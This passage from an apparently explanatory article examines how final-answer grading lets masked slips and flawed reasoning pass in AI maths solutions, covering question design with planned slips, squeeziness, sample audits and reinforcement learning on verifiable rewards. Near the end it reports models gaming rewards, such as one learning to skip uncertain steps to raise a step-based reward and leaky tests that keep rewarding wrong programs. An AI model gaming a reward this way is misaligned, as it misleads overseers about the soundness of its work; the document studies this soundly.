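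One problem that Wang and colleagues print defines a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then shortens the answer twice by adding p and q and asking only for the remainder when the sum is divided by 1,000. Since p is 16,341,804 and q is 4,084,441, the sum is 20,426,245 and the answer is 245. Any slip that changes p or q by a multiple of 1,000 does not change the answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 245 after describing seven steps and carrying out none of them. A model that had only memorised the published answer would not have been able to give p and q.

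Asking for more digits doesn't always help. Another of their problems asks for the last digit of a tower of powers, 24 to the power 24 to the power 24 and so on. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used four 24s instead of the twenty-four that the definition requires, but the last digit is 6 either way. The last three digits, 976, are also the same. To expose this mistake, the question would have to ask how many 24s there are.

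### Two or three linked answers

In the cube-root problem, the model got b right from a wrong sum (3.318 instead of 3.847). The table shows what would have happened if the question had also asked for the next terms of the continued fraction, c and d.

| Requested | Correct answer | Answer from the wrong sum | Sums that give the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| b and c | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 3.5 to 4 |
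| b, c and d | 3, 1, 5 | 3, 3, 6 | 3.833 to 3.857 |

Asking for c is enough to catch this slip. Asking for d as well narrows the range of accepted sums from a width of 1 to about 0.024.

Asking for a second answer helps expose a slip only if the slip affects that answer differently. The solution containing 0.1112 already had two answers, 0.52 and 0.48, and both were right. But asking for one circle's area as well as the ratio of two circles' areas would reveal that a solver had used the diameter instead of the radius.

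Each extra answer also gives the model another chance to slip. If each of two further answers needs its own step with a 2% chance of error, about 4% of solutions with a correct first answer will get at least one of the others wrong. Reporting the score for the first answer separately from the score for all three shows how much of the drop could come from these extra slips.

### Intermediate values

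Errors that cancel by the end of a calculation are often visible in the intermediate results. In the physics solution with an extra factor in both sectors, asking for just one sector's contribution would have exposed the error for many values of n.

Gull and colleagues check intermediate values automatically in their engineering benchmark, ENGTRACE. Each problem comes from a program that chooses the numbers and calculates every quantity in the reference solution. The evaluator looks for those quantities in the model's solution and accepts values within 0.5%.

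DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same final-answer accuracy (98.8% and 98.7%), but the program that recalculates displayed arithmetic flagged a slip in 0.6% of DeepSeek's right answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Qwen3-235B had the highest share, at 23.2%. These shares partly reflect how much working each model shows. The program could check about 10 calculations in a typical Qwen solution, 5 in a typical Claude solution and 3 in a typical DeepSeek solution.

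Searching for intermediate values marks down valid methods that never calculate one of them, and it gives credit for numbers that match by coincidence. Asking the model to report each quantity by name largely avoids coincidental matches but tells the model part of the method.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should be wider than the differences between sound solutions and narrower than the gap to the nearest plausible wrong answer. For example, one sound solution may use 9.8 for the acceleration due to gravity and another 9.81, so answers proportional to it will differ by 0.1%. If the correct answer is 1,842 and the nearest plausible wrong answer is 1,832, the gap is 0.54%. A tolerance of 0.3% accepts both sound solutions and rejects the wrong answer, whereas a tolerance of 1% accepts all three.

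Sometimes the answers from sound solutions differ from each other by more than the gap to the nearest answer produced by a slip. No tolerance can then accept all the sound solutions and reject the slip, so the setter has to specify the constants or change the numbers.

Strict answer checks can reject many near misses. In Gull and colleagues' study, the grader marked 126 answers from the five most accurate models as incorrect. Of these, 38 were within 0.2% of the reference value but didn't match the digits the question had specified.

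### Testing a question with planned slips

A setter can find out before using a question which slips it would miss:

1. Write the reference solution as a program, with one line for each step.
2. List the likely slips and add a switch to the program for each one.
3. Run the program with each slip alone and then with each pair.
4. Count the runs that end in an answer the grader would accept.
5. If there are any, change the numbers or the requested quantity and run everything again.

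With n slips there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so even 20 slips need only 210 runs.

For the equation 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13, a setter might list these six slips:

| Slip | What goes wrong | x with this slip alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the x is multiplied by 3, giving 3x − 2 | 11/3 |
| B | The bracket's minus sign becomes a plus, giving 3x + 6 | 1 |
| C | The constant changes sides but keeps its sign | 11/3 |
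| D | The total on the right is 1 too large | 16/3 |
| E | The number on the right is copied with its digits swapped | 11 |
| F | The final x has the wrong sign | −5 |

The next table shows how many slips and pairs of slips go unnoticed in five versions of the question. The correct value of x is 5 in all of them.

| Equation | Requested | Single slips missed (of 6) | Pairs missed (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
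| 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13 | Size of x, to the nearest whole number | 2 (D, F) | 2 (A with C, D with F) |
| 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13 | x to the nearest whole number | 1 (D) | 1 (A with C) |
| 3(x − 2) + 4 = 13 | x exactly | 0 | 1 (A with C) |
| 3(x − 2) + 5 = 14 | x to the nearest whole number | 1 (D) | 1 (C with D) |
| 3(x − 2) + 5 = 14 | x exactly | 0 | 0 |

Changing the numbers stops A and C from cancelling. But if the question still asks for a rounded answer, the combination of C and D now goes unnoticed, because it gives 14/3, which rounds to 5. The setter should therefore repeat the whole test after every change. Changing the numbers can never expose F in a question that asks for the size of x, so the setter has to ask for a different quantity.

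The runs also help set the tolerance. In the last version, the wrong answers closest to 5 are 14/3 and 16/3, so any tolerance below 1/3 rejects all 21 faulty runs.

The test covers only the slips on the list. Wrong answers that models have given to similar questions are a good source of more slips to add.

### Where the method comes from

Software developers use a similar method, *mutation testing*, to check their tests. They plant small faults in a program and see whether the tests fail. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes its basic assumption, the "coupling effect": tests that detect simple faults are likely to detect complex ones too. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) cites experiments by Offutt in which this held for the vast majority of combined faults.

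The third version of the equation question is an exception: it exposes every slip alone but misses the pair A and C. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) argues that one fault is more likely to hide another if the part of the program containing the second often depends on the part containing the first. A and C fit this description because C moves the constant that A has changed. But slips in separate terms of a sum can also cancel, so it is safer to test every pair.

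Testers call it *coincidental correctness* when a program runs a faulty line and still produces the right output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two forms. In the weak form, the faulty line happens to leave the program with the right values. In the strong form, which is closer to a masked error, the line produces a wrong value, but the error disappears before the output.

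*Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) describes a program that should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the program takes the remainder on division by 4. An input of 3 should give 5 but gives 9, and both leave a remainder of 1. An input of 4 exposes the fault, because the correct result, 6, leaves a remainder of 2, while the faulty result, 12, leaves 0. Every other positive even input also exposes the fault, but no positive odd input does.

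### Squeeziness

Clark and Hierons measure how much information a calculation discards. The entropy H of a quantity is the average amount of information in its value. If there are n equally likely values, H is log₂ n bits. They define

squeeziness = H(input) − H(output).

If all inputs are equally likely, this is the sum of m log₂ m over all outputs, divided by the number of inputs, where m is the number of inputs that produce a given output.

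Suppose the last value in a derivation is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, so its entropy, H(input), is 3 bits. The table compares four questions about that value.

| Requested answer | Values behind each answer | H(output) | Squeeziness | Chance that two different values give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 1 each | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Its remainder on division by 4 | 2 each | 2 bits | 1 bit | 14% |
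| Whether it is odd or even | 4 and 4 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 43% |
| Whether it is zero | 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits | 2.46 bits | 75% |

In the last row, squeeziness is (1 × log₂ 1 + 7 × log₂ 7)/8 = 2.46. The last two questions each have two possible answers, but the second is much more likely to hide an error. An older measure, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs, is 4 for both. In Clark and Hierons' simulations, squeeziness had a correlation above 0.96 with the chance in the last column, while the older measure's correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.89.

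Squeeziness is less useful for comparing calculations with different numbers of possible inputs. In *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019) therefore divide it by H(input) to get the share of information lost. In their simulations, this share had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the chance that two inputs give the same output. The simulations used abstract functions, but Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) also found a strong correlation with how often planted faults stayed hidden. Clark reports correlations of up to 0.956 for a related measure in *An Analysis of the Relationship between Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation*, based on 20 programs and 7.14 million tests.

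The share of information lost can mislead a question setter. Taking the last three digits of a random whole number below 100 million discards 62.5% of the information, while the remainder in the table discards only 33%. Yet two different values share their last three digits only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 14% for the remainder. For exam questions, the chance of a match is the more direct measure. Testing a question against planned slips is better still, because real slips aren't random. For example, a wrong digit in the ten-thousands place never changes the last three digits.

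### How often software faults stay hidden

Two studies used Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs, and got very different results. Abou Assi and colleagues added code to detect when each of 395 faults ran and when it produced a wrong value. They found 35,466 tests with strong coincidental correctness and 930 that failed, a ratio of 38 to 1. Among tests that entered the faulty method (a self-contained part of the program), 30% had the strong form and 47% the weak form. Much of the ratio comes from one large program, Closure, and without it the ratio falls to 7 to 1. Even then, 31% of the tests that entered the faulty method had the strong form.

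In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020), Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues compared faulty and corrected versions of the programs. In 258,372 runs with real faults, they found no wrong values that disappeared before the end of the faulty method. With planted faults, wrong values failed to show outside the method in 3.7% of runs. When they compared the final output of a whole program, errors disappeared in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%). One fault accounted for 41 of those 60, so the rate could be quite different for another set of faults.

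The results are easier to reconcile if most errors are still present when the method that caused them finishes, but disappear later. Abou Assi and colleagues found this in a smaller experiment on two other programs. The studies also differed in what they counted as a right result. A developer's test may check only part of the output, whereas Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method. They recommend checking intermediate results when testing a whole program, and a question setter can do the same by asking for values soon after the steps where slips are likely.

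### Pupils who get the right answer by the wrong rule

Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied 20,964 pupils' answers to 15 mathematics questions. Expert raters had found 343 right answers with flawed reasoning. Two questions accounted for 245 of them, or 71%:

- (−8) − (−5), with 138 cases
- A/10 = 9/15, which asks for A, with 107 cases

In the first question, (−8) − (−5), some pupils subtracted 5 from 8 and made the result negative "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct. Swapping the two numbers would have exposed the error, because the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. In general, the method works for (−a) − (−b) only if a is at least as large as b.

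Both questions can be answered by following a memorised procedure, but that alone doesn't explain the result. The odds of a right answer with flawed reasoning were 5.6 times as high for procedural questions as for conceptual ones, but about equal when these two questions were excluded. Imran and Bulathwela advise question setters to check whether known errors give the right answer and, if so, to change the values.

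They also used 61 of the 343 cases to test how well AI tutors could detect the flawed reasoning. T5-small, a small model trained for the task, caught 57% of the flawed answers (95% interval 45–69%). Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% (72–91%) and passed 94% of the sound answers. Two Llama models caught about as many flawed answers as Gemini, but passed only 68% and 55% of the sound ones. Giving Gemini more time to reason slightly lowered its balanced accuracy, from 87.6% to 86.2%.

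The researchers estimate that Gemini would raise about 4.3 false alarms for each real detection, because only 1.6% of all responses are right answers with flawed reasoning. The 4.3 figure is consistent with treating all the other responses as sound. In this collection, about 60% of responses are right answers with sound reasoning, so a teacher who checked only right answers would get roughly 2.6 false alarms per detection.

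Gemini had a similar weakness with solutions written by language models. It found errors in 93.5% of faulty solutions with wrong answers, but in only 83% of those with right answers.

### Auditing a random sample

Well-chosen questions still let some slips through, and an evaluator can estimate how many by auditing a random sample of the right answers. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and an audit of 100 randomly chosen right answers finds 12 with faulty working. The estimated share of questions with a right answer and sound working is

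80% × (1 − 0.12) = 70.4%.

The 95% interval for the faulty share is about 7% to 20%, so the corrected accuracy is between about 64% and 74%. The evaluator should decide which errors count before the audit and report the original 80% alongside the corrected figure. If the audit had found no faulty solutions, the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

Correcting the scores can reverse the ranking of two models. If a second model gets 78% right and an audit finds 5 faulty solutions in 100, its corrected accuracy is 74.1%, which is higher than the first model's. But its interval runs from about 69% to 76% and overlaps the first model's, so these samples are too small to show which model is better. Halving the width of an interval requires auditing about four times as many solutions.

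Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch a share r of the faulty solutions and wrongly flag a share w of the sound ones, then

true share = (flagged share − w) / (r − w).

With 12% flagged, r at 90% and w at 3%, the true share is about 10.3%, and the first model's corrected accuracy becomes 71.7%. The evaluator can estimate r and w by giving auditors some solutions known to contain errors and some known to be sound.

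Answers marked wrong also need a spot check, especially if the format or tolerance is strict. Experts who reviewed verdicts from Gull and colleagues' grader agreed with 160 of 166 "correct" verdicts but only 75 of 86 "incorrect" ones.

An evaluator who has tested the questions with planned slips can audit more of the answers most likely to hide errors. Suppose 200 of the 800 right answers are to questions that missed at least one planned slip. An audit of 50 of these finds 15 faulty solutions (30%), and an audit of 50 of the other 600 finds 2 (4%). Each rate has to be weighted by the size of its group:

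(200 × 0.30 + 600 × 0.04) / 800 = 10.5%.

Dividing the 17 faulty solutions by the 100 audited gives 17%, which is too high because half the sample came from the quarter of answers most likely to be faulty.

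## What training on final answers does to slips

Developers use final-answer grading to train models as well as to test them. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several solutions to a question, a program marks the final answers, and training makes solutions with right answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that such rewards are easy to produce where a program can check the answers, but that they don't show which step caused a success or failure.

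GRPO, a widely used method of training on final answers, scores each solution against the others for the same question. It takes the solution's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 6 of 8 answers are right, each right solution scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Every step in a solution, including any slip, gets that solution's score. If all eight answers are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

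### Single slips

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, calculate what a final-answer reward does to one step. Their simplified model picks from a fixed set of operations at each step. Training makes a choice more likely if this ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1:

P(right answer with this choice) / P(right answer without it).

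The table applies the ratio to four slips, assuming that solutions without the slip are right 90% of the time and that the slip makes no other difference to the solution.

| Slip | Right answers with the slip | Ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always changes the answer | 0% | 0 | Strong |
| Error of 0.005, answer to two decimals | 45% | 0.5 | Moderate |
| Error of 0.001, answer to two decimals | 81% | 0.9 | Weak |
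| Immaterial | 90% | 1 | None |

Training on final answers should therefore remove the slips that make answers wrong and leave many of those that only show up when someone checks the working. Barzilai and colleagues also give an upper bound on the training time needed. If the answer is still right after a wrong step with probability λ, the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − λ). The bound is therefore five times as long for a slip that stays hidden 90% of the time as for one that stays hidden half the time.

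### Pairs of slips

Suppose a model makes each of two slips 2% of the time, independently, and they cancel when both occur. Each slip then occurs alone 49 times as often as it occurs with the other. Training on final answers therefore penalises each slip far more often than it rewards the pair.

Training on final answers favours a pair of compensating slips only if the model already makes each one often. If it makes each slip with probability q, and the pair gives the right answer on a share c of the questions, a solution with the first slip is right with probability cq and one without it is right with probability 1 − q. Training therefore favours the slip only if q is above 1/(1 + c). Even if the two slips always cancel, the model must already make each one more than half the time.

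Barzilai and colleagues study a case in which two wrong choices together give the right answer to half the questions. They prove that training takes the model to 100% right answers if it starts by choosing correctly more than a third of the time. If it starts below a third, it settles on the wrong pair and stays at 50%.

The penalty is weaker when one false belief causes both slips, because neither slip occurs alone. For example, training on questions about the ratio of two circles' areas would never penalise a solver that uses the diameter in place of the radius.

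The training signal against a sign error is also weaker in a long product. With n signs, each wrong with probability p, getting one particular sign right raises the chance of a right answer by (1 − 2p)ⁿ⁻¹. If p is 2%, the increase is 96 percentage points for two signs, 69 for ten and 20 for forty. Barzilai and colleagues analyse a related problem in which the model starts by guessing which signs to include, and the advantage of a correct choice halves with each extra sign in the input. They think such an extreme case is unlikely in practice, because a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely.

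A model can recover from a slip that would make the final answer wrong by correcting it openly, correcting it silently or making a second slip that cancels it. Training on final answers rewards all three equally. The simplified model can't show this, because its choices depend on the step number and not on what it has already written. In a real model, training could make recoveries more common as well as slips rarer.

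### What happens during training

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to calculate probabilities, with a reward based mainly on the final answer. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, o4-mini found fewer errors in both the derivations and the calculations after training. This fits the argument, since such errors usually led to wrong answers, which the reward discouraged. The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely succeeded by working step by step, and after training it often stated an answer with no calculation, so counting slips alone would make this change look like an improvement.

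The argument also assumes that a slip makes no other difference to the solution, but a solution with a masked slip may use a good method that most of the model's other attempts lack. If such solutions are right 81% of the time and the average attempt 30% of the time, training makes them more likely, including their slips. Once the average passes 81%, training makes them less likely. Faulty solutions could therefore help a weak model but hinder a stronger one.

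In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to judge the working behind three models' right answers and found flaws in 20–40% of them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers, its accuracy rose but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30%. At that share, a rise in accuracy from 20% to 60% would triple the number of flawed solutions that earn a reward. Treating flawed solutions as wrong slowed the model's improvement at first but gave better results in the end.

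The researchers then gave +1 for a right answer with sound working, 0 for a right answer with flawed working and −1 for a wrong answer. A flawed solution scores above average while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below average once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. This reward improved accuracy on two sets of competition problems and one set of science questions, and lowered the share of flawed solutions. The researchers also counted guesses and jumps to the answer as flaws, so the 30% is not a rate of slips.

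*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar experiment in programming. The researchers trained a small model on 250 tasks with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The reward going to wrong programs stayed flat during training. The paper argues that random marking errors average out, but that a test that always accepts a particular wrong program keeps rewarding it. A question whose rounding always hides the same slip would keep rewarding that slip in the same way.

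### Rewarding the working

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same settings but different rewards, for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. One copy received 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The other received the mark that their rubric model gave the whole solution. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for false positives in both models' solutions to four sets of competition problems.

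| Type of false positive | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained jump to the right value ("miracle step") | 175 | 50 |
| Precondition not checked | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The rubric reward also increased the number of sound solutions. On the AIME 2024 competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer and passed Gemini's check rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

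Mang and colleagues attribute the rise from 67 to 118 to more detailed working. The rubric model's solutions grew longer, and each extra line is another chance for a small mistake. Their example is the slip in the unnecessary check at the end of the reflection problem.

This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing solutions of equal length. *FAPO* suggests that better working need not be longer, because its model's solutions became shorter as the model relied less on correcting itself. The 118 errors include any pairs that cancelled, so the experiment can't show whether compensating errors became more or less common.

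The table gives counts, not rates, and leaves out solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Experts labelled a sample of solutions with right answers and found errors in 152 of 403 (37.7%) from the answer-only model and 153 of 457 (33.5%) from the rubric model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points higher for the rubric model to about 11 lower. The evidence that the rubric reward changed the kinds of error is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made errors less common in solutions with right answers.

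### Does an answer-only reward favour sound working?

The rubric experiment compares two trained models, so it doesn't show how answer-only training changed the original model. Researchers often measure that change with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes earlier work by Yue and colleagues, in which the original model overtook the trained one once K reached the hundreds. That result suggested that training only made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

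In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that many of the original model's successes at large K have faulty working. Even 1,024 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 64% of the time. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the working are right. If 3 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 1 of those 3 has sound working, Pass@5 is 92% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

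The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution three times, and the researchers inspected some of the difficult cases themselves. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model clearly led in CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two easier sets, and it showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems. In another pair of models, where the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, the researchers found no clear lead in mathematics at large K.

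Their theoretical account assumes that sound working leads to a right answer more often than faulty working does. If the probabilities are α and β, a share p of solutions is sound, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO scores are

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound working, and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty working.

Since α is greater than β, training makes sound working more likely. But β is an average over every kind of error, and some kinds can also become more likely. Suppose 60% of solutions have sound working and are right 95% of the time, 20% have a slip that always spoils the answer, and 20% have a masked slip and are right 81% of the time. The average accuracy is 73.2%. Faulty solutions as a whole score −0.74, as the theorem predicts, but those with a masked slip score +0.18. Training therefore makes masked slips more likely until the average accuracy reaches 81%.

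Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce faulty working. They found that after 400 training steps, the model gave the right answer nearly every time on most of the training questions it had mastered, but the median share of those right answers with sound working was only about 0.7. Once there were no wrong answers left for comparison, the reward could not improve the working behind the rest.

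They also trained new copies of the original model on solutions from different stages of training. Copies trained on solutions from later stages did better on tests, even when the checker had found an error in those solutions. The later errors may have been less serious, but the experiment doesn't show what kind they were.

### Faulty solutions as training data

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, argue that answer-only rewards encourage shortcuts, and that other models trained on the resulting solutions pick up the faults. Mathematics graduate students checked solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained on final answers. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Of the 117 solutions with right answers, 49.6% met this standard. None of the 13 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems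 in this group did.

In a sample from OpenMathReasoning, a collection used for training, 42.3% of right answers had flawed reasoning, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 56%. The paper puts the flawed share at 57.7%, but its table of results gives that figure as the share of right answers with sound reasoning. The table's other figures match this, since they imply 30 sound solutions among 52 right answers. The paper also describes having the two models solve the collection's problems, so the flawed share may not apply to the solutions that developers train on.

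Few of these flaws were slips. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of the main errors and guesses 34.1%, which leaves about 6% for calculation errors, mishandled inequalities and circular arguments combined. The study has no results from before training, so it can't show whether the reward made the working worse. Its findings are compatible with Wen and colleagues' findings, because sound working can become more common and still be missing from many right answers.

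Other 2026 results leave the dispute open. *What Outcome RL Buys* finds that answer-only training mostly helps models finish within their token limit and answer more reliably, and rarely lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. The paper checks only final answers, so it can't show whether models became more reliable because they made fewer slips.

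*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support to Wen's side. Rewarding checkers only for their final verdict also made them better at finding the first wrong step. The gains were smaller for agentic tasks than for mathematics, where a right verdict depends more closely on checking each step.

*PRO-Step* (2026), a study of questions that require looking up information, supports the concern about training data. When the researchers chose preferred training examples by final answer alone, 19.8% had the right answer but contained a flawed step. Choosing them with a model that scores individual steps lowered this to 10.7%. After training on final answers alone, 40.3% of 447 right answers still had a flawed step, as judged by QwQ-32B.

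*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested, on AIME 2025, a model trained with a reward for each step. A language model judge found faulty steps in none of its 14 right answers, compared with two right answers under a rubric reward for the whole solution. With only 14 right answers, the true share with faulty steps could still be as high as about 20%.

Rewarding steps can also backfire. When Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of steps before the first error, their model learned to skip the steps it was not confident about. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled, and the solutions had more unexplained jumps.
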